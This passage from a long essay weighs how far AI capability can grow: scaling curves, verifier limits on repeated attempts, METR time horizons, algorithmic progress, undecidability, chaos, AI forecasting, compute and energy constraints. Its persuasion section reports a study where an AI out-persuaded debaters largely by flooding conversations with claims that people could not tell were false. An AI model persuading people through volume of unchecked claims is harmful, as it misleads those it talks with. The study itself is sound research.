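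| GPU-hours | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 100 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 56% |
| 100,000 | 60% (rounded up) |

The step from 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours gains 16 percentage points. The next step costs ten times as much and gains three.

One reason for the levelling off is that, in this kind of training, a model learns from differences between its attempts at the same problem. If every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, there is no difference to learn from. As training goes on, this happens with more of the problems.

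Each combination of model, method and problems has its own ceiling. Khatri and colleagues found that some changes to the method raised R_max, while many others only got the model to the same ceiling with less compute. A larger model had a higher ceiling. Developers who reach a plateau can therefore start a new curve, though the formula does not guarantee that they will find a better one. The researchers also predicted the result of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, which used their best method, from its early part. This suggests that the curve does more than fit existing data.

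### Repeated attempts

A developer can also spend compute on a finished model by letting it try each problem many times. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown and colleagues, 2024), one open model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The share of problems solved at least once often rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts.

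These are pass@k figures, so they hold in practice only if there is a way to pick out a correct attempt. The researchers could check software fixes by running tests. For mathematics problems, they tried majority voting and models trained to judge answers. Both methods stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, although the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept rising.

Most verifiers make mistakes, and this puts a limit on repeated attempts that more compute can't remove. Suppose that a model is right with probability p, and that the verifier accepts every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is right is then

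p / (p + (1 − p) f)

If a model is right in 1% of its attempts and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they don't change that proportion. On a harder problem, where the model is right once in 1,000 attempts, 91% of the accepted answers are wrong. The method is therefore least reliable on hard problems, where it would be most useful. A proof checker such as Lean avoids this problem because it accepts practically no wrong proofs.

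Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) found this limit in practice in *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They let models write programs until one passed a small set of tests, then checked the result with a fuller set. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first set and failed the second. If the stronger model was good enough, a weaker one could not match its first-try accuracy with any number of extra attempts. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

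### Naam's ladder

In October 2026 Naam ranked returns like these from linear, the best of the ordinary cases, down to saturating. In the power-law cases, output grows as the input raised to an exponent below one. The table shows the input needed to double the output, and then to double it again. Doubling a logarithm means squaring the input, so the multiple depends on the starting amount, which the logarithmic row assumes is 1,000 units.

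| Kind of return | Input needed to double output | Input needed to quadruple it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 times | 4 times |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | 4 times | 16 times |
| Power law, exponent 0.2 | 32 times | about 1,000 times |
| Power law, exponent 0.1 | about 1,000 times | about a million times |
| Logarithmic, from 1,000 units | 1,000 times | a billion times |
| Saturating | may be impossible | may be impossible |

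Naam classes the prediction error of language models as a power law and many results on inference compute as close to logarithmic. Only saturating returns impose a ceiling on ability. A logarithm grows without limit, so someone who believes that returns are logarithmic can argue that further gains will soon require an absurd amount of computing power, but not that ability must stop rising.

He mainly discusses what happens when many AI agents work in parallel. Extra agents help solve more problems, since a thousand agents can work on a thousand separate problems. For solving harder problems, he argues that the best evidence on larger teams shows logarithmic returns or worse. He also sees steep diminishing returns in other measurements at OpenAI, where the company came to use 124 times as many tokens per researcher but each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. That comparison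 is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI experiments need their own chips, which more agents don't supply.

An independent study supports part of his case. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams in 180 configurations. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did 81% better than one agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. The teams were small, so the study provides little evidence about thousands of agents.

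It is doubtful that such results will last. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that many teams of agents consist of ordinary models with elaborate prompts, and predicts that developers will train models for teamwork instead. People who have never worked together also waste a lot of effort. Naam himself says the data are limited and the returns may change.

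Naam's opponents also make assumptions about a different quantity, the output of a whole field. According to Naam, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth assume that twice as many AI researchers produce twice as many papers, while Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour speeds up software progress by 2.6 times. Because a field has many open problems at once, it could get nearly proportional returns from more agents even if the thousandth agent added almost nothing to any single problem. This holds only while there are enough separate problems worth solving. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that forecasters need to know both how fast research effort grows and how fast technology improves our ability to use that effort in parallel.

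OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes equations can't show how much ability more computing power adds unless someone also gives the problem to a much smaller team, say a tenth of the size.

### The capability index and the time horizon

Despite these diminishing returns, the most widely used measures show progress continuing or speeding up. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one number. It assumes that each model has an ability and each test a difficulty, and that a model's score on a test rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability passes the test's difficulty. A model can therefore get a rating without taking every test, and tests that every model passes don't affect the comparison. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

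METR's time horizon, given below for a 50% success rate, is easier to picture. The values come from Epoch AI's pages on its index and METR's January and May 2026 updates.

| Model | Date | Capabilities Index | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | about 3.5 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |
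| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

The index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that each doubling of the time horizon at 80% success has corresponded to a rise of about five points on the index. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, which agrees with recent measurements of it.

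Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that progress clearly accelerated on several measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but adds that it may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that this growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. While that share was tiny, developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning tenfold without adding much to the total bill.

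### What the two measures miss

METR has warned that its original tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

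The horizon's scale is uneven too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. A system can therefore go from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Part of the rise after GPT-4 may have needed little improvement in ability, and the later rise may reflect more improvement than it appears to.

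ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the results depend on METR's estimates of human working time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which would bias the trend, and ErnestScribbler could not rule this out.

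The gap between these tests and ordinary work is larger. Naam estimates from company data that AI systems achieve 80% success only on research tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Extending METR's trend would give lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Real tasks are messier than test tasks, and METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, while a specialist might need a tenth of the time.

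Still, agents' completion rates on real work are rising. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. If they hand over harder ones as the agents improve, the figures understate the gain.

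In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) takes the objection that ability can be ranked but not measured in equal units and applies it to AI tests. If the objection is right, the tests can't settle what the returns to scale are, which counts against any claim that ability as such grows logarithmically or exponentially with compute. It doesn't affect narrower claims, such as those about how much compute it takes to halve the prediction error or to win two out of three games of Hex.

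### Steady progress at a rising price

Progress can be steady despite diminishing returns if spending on compute grows exponentially. If every tenfold increase in compute adds ten points to a score, a developer that increases its compute tenfold each year gains ten points a year. If its compute stops growing, the score stops rising unless the methods improve.

The same reasoning applies to Hoffmann's formula, in which a 90-fold increase in compute halves the reducible error. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train the leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold a year, a 90-fold increase takes a little over three years. A graph of ability against time doesn't show the cost of this added compute or how long developers will be able to keep paying for it.

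AI progress seems to be getting more expensive. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. Agent use at OpenAI shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. At list prices, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, 62% more than in September. Some of that increase may have paid for extra tasks, so it doesn't cleanly measure the cost of better results.

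### How much came from better algorithms?

Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, estimated the rate of improvement from more than 200 results between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Growth in compute still contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms did. If physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year, effective compute grows about elevenfold a year, and the reducible error halves in a little under two years instead of three.

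In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the efficiency came from. By their reading, earlier estimates implied a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models and measured the loss. These innovations explained a gain of less than ten times. Others from the literature contributed a further factor of less than ten, so the two groups together explained a gain of less than 100 times.

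Most of the missing gain came from the move from LSTMs to transformers, which helps large models far more than small ones. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. A transformer relates all the tokens in a passage to one another directly, and its error falls faster than an LSTM's as compute grows. With this change included, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of about 6,900 times.

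In a hypothetical example, an old network and a new one do equally well with one unit of compute, but as compute (C) grows, the reducible error falls as C^(−0.10) for the old one and C^(−0.15) for the new one.

| Compute for the new network | Compute the old one needs to match it | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | about 3 times |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 100 times |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000 times |

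In such a case it makes little sense to divide progress between hardware and algorithms, because the better algorithm helped little without the larger computers, which would have achieved much less with the old algorithm. Researchers with small budgets have therefore seen much slower algorithmic progress than the headline figures.

A new method can occasionally replace a large amount of compute. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a network that learned from decades of weather records, beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of the quantities its developers compared. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. The sixteenfold increase in compute from halving the boxes applied to programs that calculate the physics box by box, which GraphCast did not do.

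Something besides compute may also have sped up recent progress at Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR investigated the company's internal data. Its main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's version of the capabilities index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

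Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Garicano and Imas think that faster growth in spending and other inputs may explain much of the acceleration. Compute also contributes beyond training, because the AI assistance itself runs on inference compute.

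Even if METR is right, that assistance produced a far less than proportional gain. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the index rose less than twice as fast. People may well overestimate their own productivity, but we would also expect this gap if the work that AI speeds up most is only part of what it takes to build a better model.

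## What would stay out of reach with any amount of computing power?

Even a machine with unlimited compute would fail at some tasks, and extra compute would help only slightly with many others. A task may be logically impossible, take too many steps, depend on measurements finer than anyone can make, or need a fact that the machine doesn't have. Such a limit counts against forecasts like Good's only if it is close to what people can already do.

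### Questions that no program can always answer

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could use H to build another program, D, which takes the text of any program P and uses H to determine whether P would stop if given its own text as input. D then runs forever if H's result is that P would stop, and stops if H's result is that P would run forever.

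No program can predict, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a predictor, H, existed, we could write a program D that reads a program's text, uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so H can't exist. The proof doesn't depend on H's speed, so a faster computer wouldn't help. Many other questions about programs are undecidable for similar reasons, including whether a program will ever delete a certain file.

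The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but a method can still work for a great many. A program that counts down from 100 will obviously stop. In the 2000s Microsoft researchers built a tool called Terminator that could prove that much more complicated programs stop, and such a tool can answer "don't know" when it fails. Mathematicians also settle hard cases one at a time. Before 2026, someone could have written a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stops if it finds one, but nobody knew whether it would ever stop. Alpöge and Claude's proof implies that it won't.

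### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that limits of this kind apply to machines but not to people. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

Lucas and Penrose start from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer could check, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "this theory cannot prove G". Because the theory is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true. They argue that any machine that does mathematics corresponds to some such theory, so it can't prove its own G, but a human mathematician can see that G is true. They conclude that, for any machine, the mathematician can do something it can't.

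The standard reply is that the mathematician has shown only that *if* the theory is consistent, G is true. The machine can prove that as well. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the theory is consistent, and nobody is likely to know that for a program complicated enough to match a human mathematician. People have misjudged much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic on axioms that looked obviously true, but Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

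Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their slips, and that he is concerned with what they could establish in principle. But his claim is then about ideal mathematicians, and he still needs a reason to think that no program could describe them. Turing, discussing the objection in his 1950 paper, pointed out that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits, and that outdoing one machine on one question is very different from outdoing all machines at once.

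I find little here that would help a forecaster even if Lucas and Penrose were right.

Logicians construct Gödel sentences so that a given machine can't prove them. The machine could add such a sentence as a new axiom, but the resulting stronger theory would have its own unprovable sentence. Undecidability and Chaitin's limit on proving complexity seem to apply to people as well as machines, and machines could answer many questions within those limits that people can't.

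### Searches that grow exponentially

Other problems are solvable in principle but take too long. Marks gives the example of searching every combination of bits, which takes 2ⁿ steps for n bits. With a million times the compute, the largest n that can be searched in the same time rises by only about 20.

A well-known example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. One standard method that always finds the shortest route takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities. A computer that can handle 50 cities this way could handle about 69 with a million times the computing power. Nobody has proved that a much faster method is impossible. That question is closely tied to P versus NP, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems.

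Some writers infer that machines can never do much better than people, since the work needed to solve some problems grows exponentially with their size for both. The essayist Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this inference rests on several doubtful assumptions, including that a machine must find the exact best answer in the worst possible case. In practice, researchers have found the shortest route for a problem with 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, by 2007 they had a route at most 0.0474% longer than the best possible one, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company.

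Naam once cited protein folding as a problem whose difficulty can grow exponentially. But many natural proteins fold within seconds, so the cases that matter to biologists can't require a search through every possible shape. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, after learning from structures biologists had already measured.

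Approximation doesn't always help. A nearly correct encryption key is useless, and cryptographers choose hard cases. Trying all the keys of a 128-bit cipher at 10¹⁸ keys a second would take about 11 trillion years, and with a million times the compute it would still take 11 million years. An attacker may not need to try them, though. Gwern lists other methods that the US National Security Agency has used, such as stealing keys and intercepting computers in the post to plant bugs.

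Another doubtful assumption is that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards. In chess, a small advantage at each move becomes a large one over a game and a larger one over a match. Based on their Elo ratings, the 2016 version of the chess program Komodo would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If every game had a winner, it would have won 99.8% of five-game matches.

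*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) tested whether longer searches keep improving a chess program's moves. It compared the moves Stockfish chose in 100 middle-game positions, after searches of different lengths, with the top three moves from a search of about four hours. Agreement rose steeply at first, then hardly at all. Searching about a billion positions produced one of the top three moves no more often than searching eight million. The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning.

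The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because it compares Stockfish with itself. A modern program that searches eight million positions already plays far better than any person, so performance levels off well above human level. The paper also concedes that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60% to 70% of games.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they change everything. If an error doubles in every period τ, a forecast that starts with an error ε stays within a tolerance Δ for a time

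T = τ × log₂(Δ/ε)

Measuring a thousand times as precisely makes the measurement error ε a thousand times smaller, which adds only about ten doubling times to the forecast, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Another thousandfold improvement adds about ten more.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* illustrates this with a rule that squares a number and subtracts 1.9, once a second. If the starting value is wrong by one ten-billionth, the forecast fails after 49 seconds. Measuring the starting value a million times more precisely extends the forecast to 74 seconds. Even measuring to the Planck length, below which physicists think no measurement is possible, would make the forecast last only about three times as long as the original 49 seconds.

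Weather is harder to predict in one respect, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in large ones such as storms. Measuring ever smaller features therefore extends forecasts by less and less. Meteorologists estimate that a particular day's weather can be forecast at most about 15 days ahead. The best forecasts are already useful for more than half that time, so people and their computers are close to this limit.

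Scott Alexander, of the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, grants that such barriers exist but notes that forecasters can predict some broad features much further ahead, such as whether a strong El Niño is coming. Averages can be predictable even when details aren't. A machine can also control some systems that it can't predict. Gwern quotes a remark usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on its end will fall, but a simple robot can keep it upright by correcting each small tilt.

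### Chance, secrets and lost positions

No player can do better than break even, on average, by betting on fair coin tosses. In poker, even the best player will often lose a hand because the other player has better cards. Skill shows only over many hands, and a machine with a small advantage needs to play enough of them for the luck to even out.

Computing power also can't make up for missing information. Suppose that a general encrypts a six-letter order by shifting each letter by a separate random amount, and uses each set of shifts only once. An intercepted message could then stand for any six letters. A computer can list every possibility, including ATTACK and DEFEND, but nothing in the message favours one over another. Even an infinitely fast computer could not break this cipher, though it could break the 128-bit one. A spy might still work out the general's plans from other evidence,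 such as the number of lorries outside the headquarters.

Some positions can't be won against perfect play, whatever the player does. A perfect checkers program can't beat another perfect player, and no chess program could force a win against perfect play after giving up its queen at the start. But people don't play perfectly, so a position that is hopeless against perfect play may be an easy win against a person. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a one-pawn handicap was once enough for the best people to beat the best programs, but programs can now give up the equivalent of about 2.4 pawns.

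### Facts that need an experiment

Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* quotes a letter in which the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is limited by knowledge that only observation and experiment can supply. The data-processing inequality supports his argument.

Experiments also take time. If a project needs three months of thought and nine months of waiting for mice to age, infinitely fast thinking shortens it only from 12 months to nine. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero's hours of self-play with the development of Waymo's self-driving cars, which began about 20 years ago and requires showing that the cars work on real roads at each stage.

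A better experimenter can still need fewer experiments. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and that the compounds don't interfere with one another. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. Someone who tests a mixture of half the compounds, then repeats this with whichever half contains the active one, can find it in ten tests. Without some reason to suspect particular compounds, nobody can do better than about ten, because a yes-or-no test can at best halve the possibilities. At one test a day, intelligence saves about 490 days but can't eliminate the remaining ten.

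That limit is far better than blind trial and error, but a competent chemist could also reach it, because they too would think of mixing the compounds. With more knowledge of chemistry, a machine might do better by starting with 20 plausible compounds instead of 1,000. It might also design a cheaper test, or one that measures many things at once.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a similar account in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asks, as economists do, which inputs limit output when another is plentiful. For intelligence, he lists the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of chaotic systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these to limit what AI can do at first, and AI to get around many of them later, for example by designing faster experiments or better ways to run clinical trials.

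Amodei forecasts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. That is a tenfold speedup, whereas a comparison of computing speeds might suggest a millionfold one. The tenfold figure is his judgment and doesn't follow from the list. Someone could accept every item on the list and still expect a much smaller speedup if they think that most experiments are already well chosen, or that regulators will keep their present pace.

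### Is human forecasting near the limit?

Most of these limits would still let machines outperform people, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think machines have little room to do so in many tasks that matter. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they argued that chess is unusual because in many other areas, chance in the events themselves causes some error that nobody can remove, and people already perform close to the limit this sets.

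They made two testable predictions, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes in full. The first is that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. The second makes the same claim about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

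The Brier score illustrates their reasoning. It is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a 60% chance of happening and no available information can improve on that estimate, the best possible forecast is 60%, which scores 0.24 on average. A forecaster who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.25, only 0.01 worse.

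In February 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027 (*Metaculus Launches FutureEval to Track AI Forecasting Accuracy*, 2026). People and AI systems also forecast the same 50 or so questions in the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup. Entrants can update their forecasts, and earn more points the longer those forecasts stay close to the right answer. People took the top two places in spring, and an AI from the start-up Preseen came third. Forecasters on the site then gave a 15% chance that an AI would win in summer.

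Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants on 5 September. Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, built the winning system and estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He built it on language models that had cost their developers vastly more.

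Luck matters a good deal over fifty questions, and the entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. It also reports better evidence from the Forecasting Research Institute, which announced in July that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on the institute's own test, ForecastBench. Earlier in the year, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, had objected that the test's questions with known answers leaned towards short periods. The cup, with a horizon of about four months, has the same weakness.

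Taken literally, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, because parity isn't "meaningfully" better. But their argument depends on AI leveling off near parity, and AI scores were still rising when they reached it.

### How much room is left?

In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather. He expects AI to stop improving at it soon, once it is slightly superhuman. A 2010 study he co-authored found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues.

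Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues try to keep matches even. Markets improved on a 50% guess by about 0.04 Brier points on sports, while professionals on Metaculus improve on it by 0.13, about three times as much.

Alexander then tries to estimate how much room for improvement is left, using Metaculus' scale, on which professionals score about 35 and perfect foresight about 100. If the best possible AI improved on the best people by as much as 2010 markets improved on simple models, it would score 56. Comparisons with an elite forecasting team and with chess programs give 65 and 85. If a market dominated by top human forecasters gave 50% to an event that later happened, the best possible AI would on average have given it between 54% and 62%. Alexander admits that these are rough guesses and rely on calculations by AI.

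Even a gain of four points could make a trader rich if repeated thousands of times. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. He doubted that he could multiply the larger sum as much, because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits.

The Metaculus questions are about whether something will happen, but governments more often want to know what would happen if they adopted a policy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems did much worse on these conditional questions about a year earlier, and experts thought they were still behind top human forecasters in late 2026.

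Reeves's more important objection is that forecasting is a poor test of AI's limits because so much of it is luck. He compares it to Candy Land, a children's board game in which players make no decisions, so nobody can be better at it than anyone else. A ceiling in forecasting implies nothing about mathematics or programming, where he expects AI to far surpass people. That seems right, so neither side should put much weight on the cup. He tentatively accepts persuasion as a fairer test.

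### Is human persuasion near the limit?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI that argued for the policy, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change in a control group who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

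The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
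| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. The improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also estimated the effect of each human persuader separately, and none was reliably better than the AI.

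In the last experiment, an AI and canvassers from a fundraising firm asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that trained people persuade about as well as anyone can. But the AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims alone, and people mostly couldn't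 tell which claims were false.

In this study, AI outperformed people mainly because it was faster, and its individual messages may have been no more persuasive than a champion's. That distinction hardly matters to the people being persuaded, but it matters more for Narayanan and Kapoor, because they allowed their humans to work in teams with simple tools. The debaters worked alone and couldn't paste in prepared text. A team with a good library of facts might close some of the gap, but the study didn't test this.

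The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. That is a fair reading of the evidence on persuasion in general, but the persuasion prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests. Changing someone's mind about a policy doesn't test that, though getting them to give away a few pence comes a little closer. A fairer test would be whether AI can talk people into a bad loan more often than a skilled salesman can, but an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow it.

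Narayanan's wider thesis could be true even if machines turn out to be far better than people at both tasks. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he argued that the effects of more capable systems will take decades because there are so many bottlenecks to using them in the economy.

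## How far can computing power grow, and can machines speed its growth?

Progress can continue despite diminishing returns as long as computing power keeps multiplying. The training compute of the leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, doubling about every six months. Better chips account for part of this growth, but more of it has come from developers buying more chips and running them for longer.

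### Money, chips and electricity

Ben Cottier and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They expected a single run to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. If costs kept growing at that rate, one run would cost the equivalent of about 1% of the world's annual output by 2035.

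Growth in spending would probably slow before then, and growth in compute would slow with it. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 30% a year. If budgets grew only as fast as the world economy, at 3% a year, training compute would double every 2.4 years. A tenfold increase would take about eight years, whereas it now takes less than two.

Developers can't make up the difference by extending training runs indefinitely. Chips and algorithms improve during a run, so a developer who starts later with better ones can finish first. Epoch AI calculated in 2022 that this makes runs longer than about 15 months pointless.

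In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electricity, with training spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
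| Delays in moving data between and within chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

They concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 would reach about that size by 2030, so these constraints leave room for a few more years at the present pace. This does not show that anyone would pay for such a run.

Electricity is the tightest of the four. In 2025 Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected that the largest training run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 by 2030. That is a little more than a doubling in six years, while the power drawn by the largest training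 run has been more than doubling every year. The largest run can outgrow the industry only for a short time, by taking a larger share of its electricity.

### Training data

Under Hoffmann's formula, a well-balanced model with 8,300 times Chinchilla's compute needs 200 trillion tokens of text. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written only about 300 trillion usable tokens of public text, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032. Training on the same text repeatedly helps for a few passes, but further passes add little.

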